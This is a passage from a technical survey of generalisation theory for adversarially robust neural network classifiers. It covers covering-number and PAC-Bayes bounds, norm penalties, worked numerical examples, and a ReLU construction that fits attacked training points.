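The adversarial term has a factor of √d, but it can still be small relative to the clean term, which can also grow with dimension. A uniformly mid-grey image with d = 3,072 has an ℓ2 norm of 0.5√d ≈ 27.7. If all inputs have about this norm, Khim and Loh's bound on the clean term is 27.7W/√n. The usual ℓ∞ attack adds δ√d·W/(2√n) ≈ 0.87W/√n, which is about 3% of the clean term.

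For some data distributions, robust classification requires far more examples than clean classification. Yin and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues for two well-separated spherical Gaussian classes, where a constant number of examples is enough for clean classification but robust classification needs on the order of √d, where d is the input dimension. Yin and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on 1,000 handwritten digits and found that the adversarial generalisation gap grew with the input dimension and that an ℓ1 penalty reduced it. In Chu's small convolutional networks, the gap shrank as the dimension grew.

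### Two layers, and substitutes for the adversarial loss

With a hidden layer, the adversary's best move no longer has such a simple formula. Awasthi and colleagues nevertheless bounded the complexity directly, first for a single ReLU and then for networks with one hidden layer. Let Mⱼ be the largest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) that the class allows for the weight matrix of layer j, and let r be the largest norm of a training input. Xiao and colleagues summarise the two-layer bound as being of order

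(r + δ)·√(hd)·√(log n)·M₁M₂/√n.

For deeper networks, researchers replaced the adversarial loss with a surrogate that is easier to analyse. Khim and Loh unfold the network into a tree with one branch for each path from the input to the output, and give the adversary extra power by letting it choose a different perturbation for each path. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units has 10,000 paths. The complexity of the unfolded class grows with depth l only as √l and has no explicit width factor, although the norms in it can grow with width.

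Letting the adversary choose a separate perturbation for each unit can make the surrogate much larger than the true loss. Suppose the network computes |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the adversary wants to increase the output at x = 0. A real perturbation of size δ raises the output to δ. If the adversary can move x right by δ for the first unit and left by δ for the second, the output is 2δ.

Yin and colleagues used another surrogate, a semidefinite relaxation that applies to one hidden layer and ℓ∞ attacks. Their bound depends only logarithmically on d if the class limits the ℓ1 norm of the first layer's weights. Gao and Wang (2021) used the loss under the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. Xiao and colleagues object that this analysis requires the gradient of the loss to be at least some κ > 0 everywhere, and that the bound tends to infinity as κ tends to 0. The objection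 is serious for ReLU networks, which can be constant over whole regions.

Khim and Loh's theorem does bound the adversarial risk:

A(f) ≤ (surrogate loss on the sample) + (terms of order 1/√n).

This guarantee is valid, and it is useful when the surrogate loss is small. But it does not bound the robust generalisation gap, because Â(f) does not appear in it. If adversarial training reaches Â(f) = 0 while the surrogate loss on the sample is 0.5, the theorem allows a gap of 0.5 for every n, and there is no way to tell how much of that 0.5 comes from the network and how much from the surrogate.

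Other researchers tried the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers it does not increase under attack, so it cannot explain why robust generalisation is harder. According to Xiao and colleagues, the adversarial versions for deep networks either come without a method of computing them or assume that the adversary chooses from finitely many perturbations, although a perturbation ball contains infinitely many.

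### Why layer-by-layer proofs fail

For ordinary losses, the classic proof removes one layer at a time. Removing the last weight matrix contributes a factor of M_l and removing the ReLU before it contributes a factor of 2, so l-layer networks have at most 2M_l times the complexity of (l − 1)-layer networks. Repeating this for each layer gives a bound of order 2^l·r·M₁⋯M_l/√n. In 2018, Golowich and colleagues reduced the 2^l to √l by applying the same steps inside a logarithm.

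This induction requires the inputs to stay the same as we remove layers, but the adversary's choice of input depends on the weights in those layers. For example, consider the network f(x) = v·max(0, x) at x = 1, with label +1 and δ = 0.6. To lower the score, the adversary moves x to 0.4 if v = 1 and to 1.6 if v = −1. Removing the last weight v leaves max(0, x), evaluated at a point that depends on v. But the adversarial complexity of max(0, x) alone uses that function's own worst point, which is 0.4 whatever v is. So a bound for l − 1 layers does not give a bound for l layers.

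A second kind of proof, which Bartlett and colleagues used in 2017, approximates each layer's possible outputs with a finite list, starting from the first layer. It fails for the same reason. Under adversarial attack, the input to each layer depends on the weights of all the later layers.

### One point for two networks

Xiao, Fan, Sun and Luo posted a solution in 2022, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in June 2026. Xiao and colleagues describe it as the first bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks. It starts from a simple fact about maxima. Fix a training example, let h₁ and h₂ be the losses of two networks as functions of the input, and let x₁ and x₂ be their worst points in the perturbation ball. Then the ball contains a point x̄, the intermediate adversarial example, with

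|h₁(x₁) − h₂(x₂)| ≤ |h₁(x̄) − h₂(x̄)|.

For the proof, suppose h₁(x₁) is at least h₂(x₂), and choose x̄ = x₁. Since x₂ is the worst point for h₂, we have h₂(x₁) ≤ h₂(x₂). Therefore h₁(x₁) − h₂(x₂) ≤ h₁(x₁) − h₂(x₁), which is the claim. In the opposite case, the same argument works with x̄ = x₂.

If two networks' ordinary losses are close at every point of the ball, their adversarial losses are also close, so we don't need to know where the worst points are.

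Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with the one-dimensional linear function wx. Let x = 1, δ = 0.6 and the label be +1, so that the adversary wants wx′ to be small. For w = 2 the lowest value is 0.8, at x′ = 0.4. For w = −1 it is −1.6, at x′ = 1.6. These values differ by 2.4. At the single point x̄ = 1.6 the two functions equal 3.2 and −1.6, a difference of 4.8, which is indeed larger. In general x̄ lies within r + δ of the origin, so

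|min w₁x′ − min w₂x′| ≤ |w₁ − w₂|·(r + δ).

This inequality lets us replace the infinite class with a ζ-cover, a finite list of functions such that every function in the class lies within ζ of one on the list. If |w| ≤ M, about M(r + δ)/ζ weights spaced 2ζ/(r + δ) apart are enough. Without an adversary, the number is Mr/ζ. For M = r = 1, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, the attack lengthens the list from 10 functions to 11.

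### Covering the weights of a deep network

For a deep network, list weight matrices for each layer and combine them in every possible way. To compare a network f with a nearby network on the list, hold x̄ fixed and swap the matrices one layer at a time. Swapping layer j for a matrix at Frobenius distance ηⱼ changes the output at x̄ by at most

ηⱼ × (the product of the other layers' norms) × ‖x̄‖₂.

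If we measure r in the norm of the attack, the last factor is at most D(r + δ), where D converts that norm into the ℓ2 norm. For ℓ_a attacks, D is max{1, d^(1/2−1/a)}, which equals 1 for ℓ2 attacks and √d for ℓ∞ attacks. This is the same factor as for linear classifiers with an ℓ2 limit.

Write P = D(r + δ)M₁⋯M_l. No network in the class can produce an output larger than P under attack. With ηⱼ = ζMⱼ/(lP), each swap changes the output by at most ζ/l, and all l swaps together change it by at most ζ. For a layer with k weights, a list of (3Mⱼ/ηⱼ)^k matrices is long enough. Multiplying over the layers gives, for a network with p weights in total and a loss with K = 1,

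log(length of the list) ≤ p·log(3lP/ζ).

Covering the weights themselves avoids the difficulty with layer-by-layer proofs, because the weights do not depend on the input. But it also makes the bound depend on the number of weights.

The remaining step turns lists into a complexity bound. A coarse list is short but inaccurate, and a fine one is accurate but long. Dudley's integral, a standard result, combines lists at all scales:

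Rad_δ(F) ≤ (12/√n) × ∫ √(log(length of the ζ-list)) dζ,

where ζ runs from 0 to half the largest distance between two members of the class. Outputs lie between −P and P, so that half-distance is at most P. The average of log(P/ζ) over this range is 1, and the integral is therefore at most P√(p(log(3l) + 1)).

Xiao and colleagues allow for a range twice as wide and state the result with a larger constant:

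Rad_δ(F) ≤ (24K/√n) · D · (r + δ) · √(p·log(3l)) · M₁M₂⋯M_l.

For a network of depth l and width h (counting the input as a layer), p is at most lh², so apart from K and D the bound is of order (r + δ)·h·√(l log l)·M₁⋯M_l/√n. For two layers, it improves on the bound of Awasthi and colleagues by a factor of √(log n). A companion theorem limits the largest ℓ1 row norm of each matrix instead of its Frobenius norm. Its bound has no factor D for any attack norm, but these row norms can be much larger than the Frobenius norms.

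### Several classes

With several classes, Xiao and colleagues use a ramp loss, which is 1 when the margin is at or below 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at a chosen level γ, and stays there. The theorem then bounds the adversarial error rate on new data by

(the share of training examples whose margin falls to γ or below somewhere in the ball) + 2·Rad_δ(F) + 3√(log(2/τ)/(2n)).

The bound on Rad_δ(F) is the earlier one with 48/γ in place of 24K. The proof shows that the margin changes by at most twice the ℓ2 distance the score vector moves. A factor of √2 is enough because only two scores matter at a time, and it would reduce the 48 to about 34.

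Khim and Loh's multi-class bound has the number of classes as an explicit factor because they treat the scores one by one. Xiao and colleagues treat the score vector as a whole, so the number of classes affects their bound only through the size and norm of the last layer. Suppose a network has 20,000 weights before its last layer, which takes 100 inputs. Going from one output to ten raises the total number of weights, p, from 20,100 to 21,000, which increases √p by only 2%.

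A large γ reduces the complexity term but increases the share of training examples that count as failures. Doubling all of a network's scores also doubles its margins, so the product of norms matters only relative to γ. For the trained image classifiers in the same paper, the bound exceeds a billion.

### Which factors are necessary?

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some activation function and some sample, the complexity of the worst margins is at least a constant times

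D·(r + δ)·M₁⋯M_l/√n.

Their proof takes the identity as the activation function, which makes the network linear, so the linear result applies. The proof therefore doesn't cover ReLU networks, but a similar argument does, at least for ℓ2 attacks. Suppose all n training inputs are the same vector x of norm r, with label −1. We consider only networks with one active unit per layer, whose first-layer weights point in the direction of x and have norm t between 0 and M₁. The adversary can raise the output of such a network to t(r + δ)M₂⋯M_l. The best match to the random signs uses t = M₁ if their sum is negative and t = 0 if it is positive. Averaging over the signs gives a complexity of about 0.4(r + δ)M₁⋯M_l/√n.

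The upper and lower bounds both contain the radius, the product of norms, the dimension factor and the rate 1/√n, so no proof can remove them for these classes. A separate result by Yin and colleagues also supports the √d factor for ReLU networks under ℓ∞ attack. They proved a lower bound containing δ√(d/n) for classes that limit the product of the layers' ℓ2 operator norms.

The factor √(p·log(3l)), which depends on the depth and width, appears only in the upper bound. It is an open question whether robustness makes this factor necessary. The factor more likely comes from the proof method, because the width enters through a count of the weights, and Golowich and colleagues' bound for ordinary losses has no width factor.

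Xiao and colleagues say their bound depends on depth and width in a way comparable to Bartlett and colleagues' bound for ordinary losses, where the corresponding factor lies between l^(3/2) and l^(3/2)·h. That comparison is fair at the upper end of the range. But Bartlett and colleagues multiply operator norms, which can be much smaller than Frobenius norms. The 100 × 100 identity matrix has operator norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10, so for three such layers the products of the norms would differ by a factor of 1,000.

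### A network with 20,100 weights

Consider a network with 100 inputs and three layers, of widths 100, 100 and 1. It has 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100 weights. Let every Frobenius norm be at most 1, let the data lie in the unit ℓ2 ball, and let the adversary use ℓ2 perturbations with δ = 0.1. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and has K = 1, and the sample has n = 50,000 examples. Then D = 1, r + δ = 1.1 and log(3l) = log 9 ≈ 2.197, so

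Rad_δ(F) ≤ 24 × 1.1 × √(20,100 × 2.197)/√50,000 ≈ 24.8.

The complexity of such losses cannot exceed ½, so this upper bound is vacuous, at 50 times the maximum possible value. It is also more than 12,000 times the lower bound for ReLU networks, which is about 0.002. The upper bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 30.8 million. The robust generalisation gap involves twice the complexity, so the theorem becomes informative about the gap only at four times as many examples, about 123 million.

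An ℓ∞ attack of the same radius makes D = √100 = 10 and raises the bound to 248. Much of that increase is avoidable because the proof only needs the ℓ2 length of x̄, which is at most 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 here. Using 2 instead of 11 lowers the bound to 45.

Large constants, more than the idea of covering the weights, explain the figure of 123 million. Suppose we skip Dudley's integral, use a single list with ζ = 0.05, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to every network on it, as in the counting bound for finite classes. The logarithm of the list's length is at most 20,100 × log(198) ≈ 106,300. Every network's adversarial loss is within 0.05 of that of a listed network, both on the sample and on the population, so the gap is at most

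2 × 0.05 + √(106,300/100,000) ≈ 1.13.

This bound is still vacuous at n = 50,000, but it falls below 1 at about 66,000 examples. For very large n, Dudley's integral is the better choice because using a single list makes the bound larger by a factor of about √(log n).

For this network, however, the Lipschitz argument gives a much better bound at n = 50,000. A matrix's operator norm never exceeds its Frobenius norm, so C ≤ 1 and A(f) exceeds the clean risk by at most KCδ = 0.1. The bound of Golowich and colleagues puts the clean complexity at no more than (√(2l log 2) + 1)/√n ≈ 0.014. The clean generalisation gap is at most twice that plus the confidence term of 0.022, which gives 0.05. Since the clean loss on the sample is at most Â(f), the robust generalisation gap is at most 0.15.

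This bound never falls below 0.1, however large the sample, whereas the covering bounds go to zero. The single-list bound falls below this one at roughly nine million examples. With the constants in Xiao and colleagues' theorem, the crossover comes at about 12 billion examples.

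## Can the bound be tied to the weights of one trained network?

The covering bound uses caps M₁, …, M_l on the layers' norms, which the analyst has to fix before training. A network whose norms end up far below the caps gets the same bound as one that reaches them. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead use the norms of the trained weights. They still hold for all networks at once, but the value of the bound depends on the network.

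### The price of describing the weights

Take a trained network, write w for the list of its weights, and add independent Gaussian noise u with standard deviation σ to each of them. This gives a cloud of networks centred on w. Before seeing the data, choose a second cloud, the prior. A simple choice is Gaussian noise with the same σ centred on zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures the cost of describing a network from the first cloud to someone who knows only the second. Here

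KL = (‖W₁‖_F² + … + ‖W_l‖_F²)/(2σ²),

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. A single weight of 1 costs 50 units when σ = 0.1 and half a unit when σ = 1. More noise makes the description cheaper because the exact value of the weight matters less.

McAllester proved in 1999 that, with probability at least 1 − τ over the draw of the sample, every w satisfies

(average error of the noisy networks on new data) ≤ (their average error on the sample) + 2√(2(KL + log(2n/τ))/(n − 1)).

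The KL term replaces the log N term in the counting bound. If the prior is uniform over N networks and we add no noise, the KL term for any one of them is exactly log N.

This theorem is about the noisy networks, but people deploy w itself. Neyshabur and colleagues bridged the two in 2017. Suppose that, with probability at least ½, the noise changes every difference between two class scores by less than γ/2, at every input. Keep only the noise that does this. Wherever the trained network is wrong, its margin is at most 0, so the noisy network's margin is at most γ/2. And wherever the noisy network's margin is at most γ/2, the trained network's margin is at most γ. It follows that

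(error on new data) ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + 4√((KL + log(6n/τ))/(n − 1)).

So we want as much noise as the margins can stand. To find out how much that is, let Uⱼ be the noise in layer j and suppose its operator norm is at most ‖Wⱼ‖/l. Then the scores at x move by at most

e·‖x‖₂·‖W₁‖⋯‖W_l‖·Σⱼ ‖Uⱼ‖/‖Wⱼ‖.

The proof changes one layer at a time, as in the covering bound. The new factor e appears because noise increases the stretch of each of the other layers by a factor of at most 1 + 1/l, and (1 + 1/l)^l is below e ≈ 2.718. This inequality is the key step of the method because it determines the largest safe σ and therefore KL.

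### When the attack moves too

The inequality compares two networks at the same input, but the adversary's choice of input depends on the weights, so the scores can jump. The same difficulty arises in the layer-by-layer proofs.

For example, take the input x = 0 with δ = 1, and let the correct class have score 5x + 1 and the other class have score vx. If v = 5.01, the margin is 1 − 0.01x, so the adversary moves to x = 1, where the scores are 6 and 5.01. If v = 4.99, the adversary moves to x = −1, where the scores are −4 and −4.99. Changing the weight v by 0.02 therefore changes both scores by 10.

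Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, dealt with this by restricting how the attack can move. They proved separate bounds for three attacks. The simplest, the fast gradient method, moves the input a distance δ along the gradient of the loss. When the gradient is close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can reverse its direction, so they assume, as Gao and Wang later did, that its norm is at least κ > 0 at every point within δ of the data. They also assume smooth activation functions such as tanh, which excludes ReLU. Their complexity term is the one for clean data, with r + δ in place of the largest input norm r, multiplied by 1 + E, where

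E = (δ/κ)·‖W₁‖⋯‖W_l‖·(‖W₁‖ + ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ + … + ‖W₁‖⋯‖W_l‖).

For three layers of operator norm 1, δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, E is 30, which makes the complexity term 31 times as large as it would be without E. With κ = 0.001, the factor is 301. Small values of κ are realistic because the gradient of the usual classification loss tends to zero as the network's predicted probability for the correct class approaches 1. Farnia and colleagues plotted the gradient norms of one network at its training images and found them bounded away from zero, but the assumption must hold at every point near the data.

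For the projected gradient method, which takes many small steps, the extra term can grow geometrically with the number of steps. Each theorem also covers only one attack, so a network with a good bound for the one-step attack may still fail against a stronger attack.

### A bound on the worst margin

In the example with two scores, the scores jump when v changes, but the worst margin, which is the margin at the attacked point, is 0.99 for both values of v. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) bases its proof on this property. It defines the robust margin at x for two classes i and j as the lowest value of fᵢ(x′) − fⱼ(x′) over the perturbation ball.

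As with the intermediate adversarial example, it is enough to compare the two networks' ordinary margins at a single point of the ball. That point has length at most r + δ, so weight noise changes a robust margin by at most

2e·(r + δ)·‖W₁‖⋯‖W_l‖·Σⱼ ‖Uⱼ‖/‖Wⱼ‖.

No gradient appears, so the argument needs neither κ nor smoothness. The rest of the clean proof still holds with robust margins in place of ordinary ones.

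Here is the result in full. Take ReLU networks without biases, inputs of ℓ2 norm at most r, ℓ2 attacks of radius δ, and any margin γ > 0. With probability at least 1 − τ, every network satisfies

A(f) ≤ Â_γ(f) + c·√( [(r + δ)²·l²·h·log(lh)·Φ(f) + log(l·n/τ)] / (γ²n) ),

Φ(f) = ‖W₁‖²⋯‖W_l‖² · Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖_F²/‖Wⱼ‖².

A(f) is the adversarial error rate, Â_γ(f) is the share of training examples whose margin falls to γ or below somewhere in the ball, and c is a constant. Because the prior also uses the noise level σ, σ cannot depend on the trained weights. The proof therefore fixes a grid of noise levels in advance, which affects only the second logarithm. When δ = 0, the bound is the same as Neyshabur and colleagues' clean bound.

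For ℓ_a attacks, r + δ is multiplied by the same factor D as in the covering bound. For attacks that are not balls, the length of the longest adversarial input replaces r + δ. In residual networks, where each layer adds its input to its output, ‖Wⱼ‖ + 1 replaces ‖Wⱼ‖, so the product for ten layers of norm 1 is 1,024 instead of 1. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to the class on which a network performs worst under attack, which an average error rate can hide.

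### Two bounds for the same weights

Apart from constants, the main terms compare with those of the covering bound as follows.

| | Covering bound | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Input norm and attack | r + δ | r + δ |
| Margin | 1/γ | 1/γ |
| Norms | product of Frobenius norms | product of operator norms, times √(Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖_F²/‖Wⱼ‖²) |
| Depth and width | h·√(l·log(3l)) | l·√(h·log(lh)) |

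Suppose a network has three weight matrices, each the 2 × 2 identity, for a total of 12 weights. The two classes are at the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each input can be perturbed within a ball of radius δ = 0.1. The worst margin in either ball is 0.86, so with γ = 0.8 no training example counts as a failure. Each matrix has operator norm 1 and Frobenius norm √2. With n = 50,000 and the constants from the two proofs, the covering bound on the adversarial error is about 8.6 and the PAC-Bayes bound is about 13.5. Both bounds are vacuous because they exceed 1, although the true error is zero.

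Widening the same network to 100 inputs and 100 classes, with 100 × 100 identity matrices, raises each Frobenius norm to 10 but leaves the worst margin and the operator norms unchanged. The covering bound grows to about 152,000 and the PAC-Bayes bound to about 1,010. The covering bound multiplies the three Frobenius norms, while the PAC-Bayes bound adds their squares.

The 2 × 2 case shows that Xiao, Sun and Luo overstate their result when they say their PAC-Bayes bound is tighter than the other norm-based bounds for robust generalisation. Depth also makes it looser relative to the covering bound. For 20 layers of width 100 whose matrices have rank one and norm 1, so that the Frobenius and operator norms are equal, the covering bound is less than half the PAC-Bayes bound. In the wide layers of practical networks, though, Frobenius norms are usually several times the operator norms, so the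 PAC-Bayes bound should be much smaller than the covering bound.

Part of the looseness comes from converting a bound for noisy networks into one for w. Xiao, Sun and Luo mention a non-vacuous 2023 PAC-Bayes bound by Mustafa and colleagues for networks that keep their noise when in use.

Their own bound has the same form as the clean one. They conclude from this that terms like E came from the older proofs and not from robustness itself, which follows, since a bound without those terms is true. They also conclude that robust generalisation is worse in practice probably because adversarial training produces weights with a larger Φ relative to the margin. In their experiments on three image datasets, the bound was larger after adversarial training. But an upper bound can grow without the generalisation gap growing, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

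### Does a successful penalty support the bound?

Training can penalise every norm in these bounds, and several groups have done so and reported higher accuracy under attack. This is evidence that the penalty helps, but it supports the bound only if the improvement comes from a smaller gap between performance on training and test data. Even then, other explanations are possible.

Farnia and colleagues capped the operator norm of each layer at β, which is called spectral normalisation. Whenever an update pushed a matrix's norm above β, they scaled the matrix back. For convolutional layers, they estimated the norm by repeatedly passing a vector through the convolution and its transpose, which avoids writing out the huge matrix. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, spectral normalisation raised the test accuracy of one convolutional network (AlexNet) by 9 percentage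 points under the one-step attack and 11 under the many-step attack. It also improved most of their 42 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method.

Their experiment with random labels is better evidence for the theory than these gains. Networks given only adversarial training could still fit randomly labelled photographs, while networks with suitably capped norms struggled to do so and were at least as accurate on the true labels. One would expect this if the norms measure a network's capacity to fit noise. Normalisation tightened the margin-based bounds by a factor of about 100,000 under both attacks, far out of proportion to the 10-point gain. More recently, *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) reports that a penalty on the same norms improved certified robustness for majority-vote classifiers.

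In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) start from the 2023 bound but let the noise in different weights be correlated. Their bound contains the noise's correlation matrix, and they train networks with a penalty that keeps the correlations small. To connect the noise to a real network, they treat the weights as Gaussian, with a covariance given by the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. They keep only the part that depends on the activations entering a layer, and for speed they apply the penalty to the last layer alone. In effect, the penalty discourages the final features from duplicating one another.

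The theorem gives little reason to expect this to work. Its correlation terms are smallest when the noise is independent, the case Xiao, Sun and Luo had already covered. Jin and colleagues object that independent noise is unrealistic, but the noise is a tool used in the proof, so an analyst may choose independent noise for any trained network, whatever the correlations in its features.

The penalty seems to help. For a ResNet-18 under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255, accuracy against a 20-step gradient attack rose from 52.8% to 55.1% on CIFAR-10, from 28.0% to 30.6% on CIFAR-100, and from 60.9% to 64.8% on SVHN, a set of digit photographs. Clean accuracy rose slightly too, and training took about 20% longer. Gains against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, were mostly smaller. A wide network that already used two other defences lost 0.3 points. With a million generated training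 images, the gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.4 points.

Jin and colleagues also varied the weight of the penalty on CIFAR-10, which is the closest they come to testing the bound. All figures are percentages.

| Penalty weight | Training accuracy, 20-step attack | Test accuracy, 20-step attack | Gap | Test accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 | 48.5 |
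| 0.1 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 | 48.3 |
| 0.2 | 60.27 | 54.59 | 5.68 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 | 46.5 |
| 0.4 | 58.41 | 52.92 | 5.49 | 46.7 |

The gap shrinks steadily up to a penalty weight of 0.3, which is consistent with the theory. But two thirds of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on the training set, and at 0.3 the network is less accurate against AutoAttack than the unpenalised one. Almost any regulariser that makes the training set harder to fit could produce this pattern.

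Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, analyse a different penalty, which is on the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the input). To first order, an ℓ2 attack of size δ raises the loss by at most δ times the norm of the loss's gradient, and that norm is at most a constant times the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. Their training objective is therefore the clean loss plus a multiple of the squared Frobenius norm. For ℓ∞ attacks, they penalise the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries. They bound the generalisation gap of this objective using Rademacher complexity rather than PAC-Bayes, and the bound is smaller when the average Jacobian norm on the training inputs is smaller.

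It doesn't bound the adversarial risk, because a ReLU network can change slope inside the perturbation ball. At x = −0.1 the function max(0, x) has derivative 0, yet an adversary with δ = 0.6 can raise its output to 0.5. The proof also has a gap, because one lemma assumes that the Jacobian changes gradually with the weights as long as no ReLU receives exactly 0. A single ReLU with weights (0.001, 1) at the input (1, 0) is on, and its gradient has length about 1. With weights (−0.001, 1) it is off and its gradient is zero, although it receives a nonzero value in both cases.

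Wu and Li trained a five-layer ReLU network on 1,000 handwritten digits and attacked it with δ = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. A light penalty cut the squared Jacobian norm from 1,280 to 10.3 and raised test accuracy under attack from 69.2% to 86.7%. Training accuracy under attack rose even more, from 81.8% to 100%, so the gap between the two widened from 12.6 to 13.3 points. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the gap to 11.3 points but added only 0.9 points of test accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better fit to the attacked training images, which a bound on the generalisation gap doesn't explain.

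## How can a ReLU network reach zero adversarial training loss?

Over-parameterised networks can fit every attacked training input, and the norm-based bounds are usually vacuous for them. Another approach is to construct such a network explicitly and study it. Shi and colleagues do this with a ReLU network that outputs the recorded label yᵢ everywhere in the ball around xᵢ, for all n training examples, even where the label is wrong. Away from the training balls, it matches a second network, the teacher, which can be any network. The paper considers ℓ∞ attacks, so each ball is a cube with sides of length 2δ.

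### A bump for each training input

Start with a single coordinate t and an interval from a to b. Choose an edge width τ > 0 and combine four ReLUs:

T(t) = [max(0, t − a + τ) − max(0, t − a) − max(0, t − b) + max(0, t − b − τ)]/τ.

The graph of T is a trapezoid. T is 0 until t = a − τ, where the first ReLU switches on and T starts to rise with slope 1/τ. T reaches 1 at t = a, where the second ReLU cancels the slope. The third ReLU makes T fall from t = b, and the fourth keeps it at 0 from t = b + τ onwards.

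In d dimensions, build one trapezoid for each coordinate of xᵢ, with a and b at distance δ on either side. The bump around xᵢ is

Γᵢ(x) = max(0, T₁(x₁) + … + T_d(x_d) − (d − 1)).

Inside the cube, every trapezoid equals 1, so the sum is d and the bump is 1. If any coordinate differs from xᵢ's by δ + τ or more, its trapezoid is 0, the others add up to at most d − 1, and the bump is 0. In the thin shell between these two regions, the bump takes values from 0 to 1.

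### Labels inside, teacher outside

As long as the bumps don't overlap, the sum y₁Γ₁(x) + … + yₙΓₙ(x) equals yᵢ on the ball around xᵢ. That is already enough for zero hinge loss, but this sum is 0 nearly everywhere else, so it would be useless on new data. Shi and colleagues therefore bring in the teacher g and aim for

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢΓᵢ(x) + g(x)·(1 − Σᵢ Γᵢ(x)).

A ReLU network is piecewise linear and can't multiply two varying quantities exactly, so they use an approximate product gate. It relies on the identity uv = ½[(u + v)² − u² − v²], which reduces products to squares. A small ReLU network Q can approximate the square of a number between 0 and 1 by joining exact squares with straight lines. Each further layer halves the spacing of the joins and divides the error by four, so an error of ε takes about log(1/ε) layers. The gate is

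2[Q(|u + v|/2) − Q(|u|/2) − Q(|v|/2)].

When v = 0, the first two terms cancel and Q(0) = 0, so the gate outputs exactly 0. This matters more than the size of ε. On a training ball v = 1 − ΣΓᵢ is exactly 0, and so no trace of the teacher remains. (The gate needs inputs between −1 and 1, so Shi and colleagues divide the teacher by its largest absolute value c and multiply by c afterwards.)

The product is in fact more than the job requires. Write B(x) for the sum of the bumps. Two ReLUs,

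max(0, g(x) − cB(x)) − max(0, −g(x) − cB(x)),

give exactly g(x) where B = 0 and exactly 0 where B = 1. They differ from the product only in the shells, which don't affect the training loss.

### Zero loss on every ball

Any two distinct training inputs are at least 2q apart in the ℓ∞ norm, and a bump vanishes at distance δ + τ from its centre. So the bumps don't overlap if δ + τ ≤ q. Shi and colleagues take τ ≤ δ and δ < q/3, which makes δ + τ less than 2q/3.

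On the ball around xᵢ, Γᵢ = 1, all other bumps are 0, the gate outputs 0, and f(x) = yᵢ. Since yᵢ is −1 or +1, the product yᵢf(x) is 1 and the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − 1) = 0. This holds at every point of the ball, including the worst one, so Â(f) = 0. The squared loss is also 0 because f(x) = yᵢ throughout the ball.

Any δ < q gives zero loss if the edge width is at most q − δ, so the condition δ < q/3 is stricter than zero loss requires. The stricter condition also keeps apart the larger cubes of radius 2δ + τ, from which an adversary can push a new input into a bump.

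On real data, q may be too small to meet the condition. Shi and colleagues argue that the condition is easy to meet on CIFAR-10 because q is at most n^(−1/d), which is nearly 1 when d = 3,072. But this is an upper limit, so it can't show that q is large, and with pixel values from 0 to 1, q can't exceed ½. They also quote a distance of 0.21 between the closest images of different classes, but q also depends on pairs within a class, and two nearly identical photographs of one dog would make it tiny.

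Summing the bumps of each class separately and capping each sum at 1 fixes this. Bumps with the same label can then overlap, so zero loss requires only δ < s/2, where s is the smallest distance between training inputs with different labels.

The logistic loss never reaches zero, because log(1 + exp(−m)) is positive for every finite margin m. Shi and colleagues instead make it small by multiplying the network by log(1/β) for some small β, which leaves the adversarial error rate unchanged. The margin on every training ball becomes log(1/β), and the loss becomes log(1 + β), which is less than β. For β = 0.001 the multiplier is only 6.9. Shi and colleagues call these networks global minima, which isn't quite right, because a larger multiplier always lowers the loss further, so no minimum exists.

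The hinge loss has infinitely many true minimisers, since each edge width τ gives a different function with zero loss. The teacher can also be chosen freely. For example, replacing g with −g reverses the predictions outside the bumps but leaves the training loss at zero. How well the network does on new data therefore depends on the teacher and on how much of the input space the bumps cover.

### Three points, one mislabelled

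Take the inputs 1, 3 and 5 from the toy population, where input 1 has label −1 and the rest have label +1. Suppose someone has recorded input 3 as −1 by mistake. Here q = 1, so δ = 0.3 meets the condition, and we set τ = 0.1. The teacher is

g(x) = −1 + 2max(0, x − 1) − 2max(0, x − 2),

which rises from −1 at x = 1 to +1 at x = 2 and is right on the whole population. With an exact product, the network has these values:

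| x | Teacher g(x) | Sum of bumps | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.3 | −1 to −0.4 | 1 | −1 |
| 1.35 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.65 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.65 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.7 to 3.3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3.35 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4.7 to 5.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The teacher's adversarial hinge losses on the three examples are 0.6, 2 and 0, an average of 0.87. The combined network has zero loss on all three, but as a result it predicts wrongly at every point between 2.65 and 3.35. Halving τ would move the left end of that interval to 2.675 and leave the training loss at zero.

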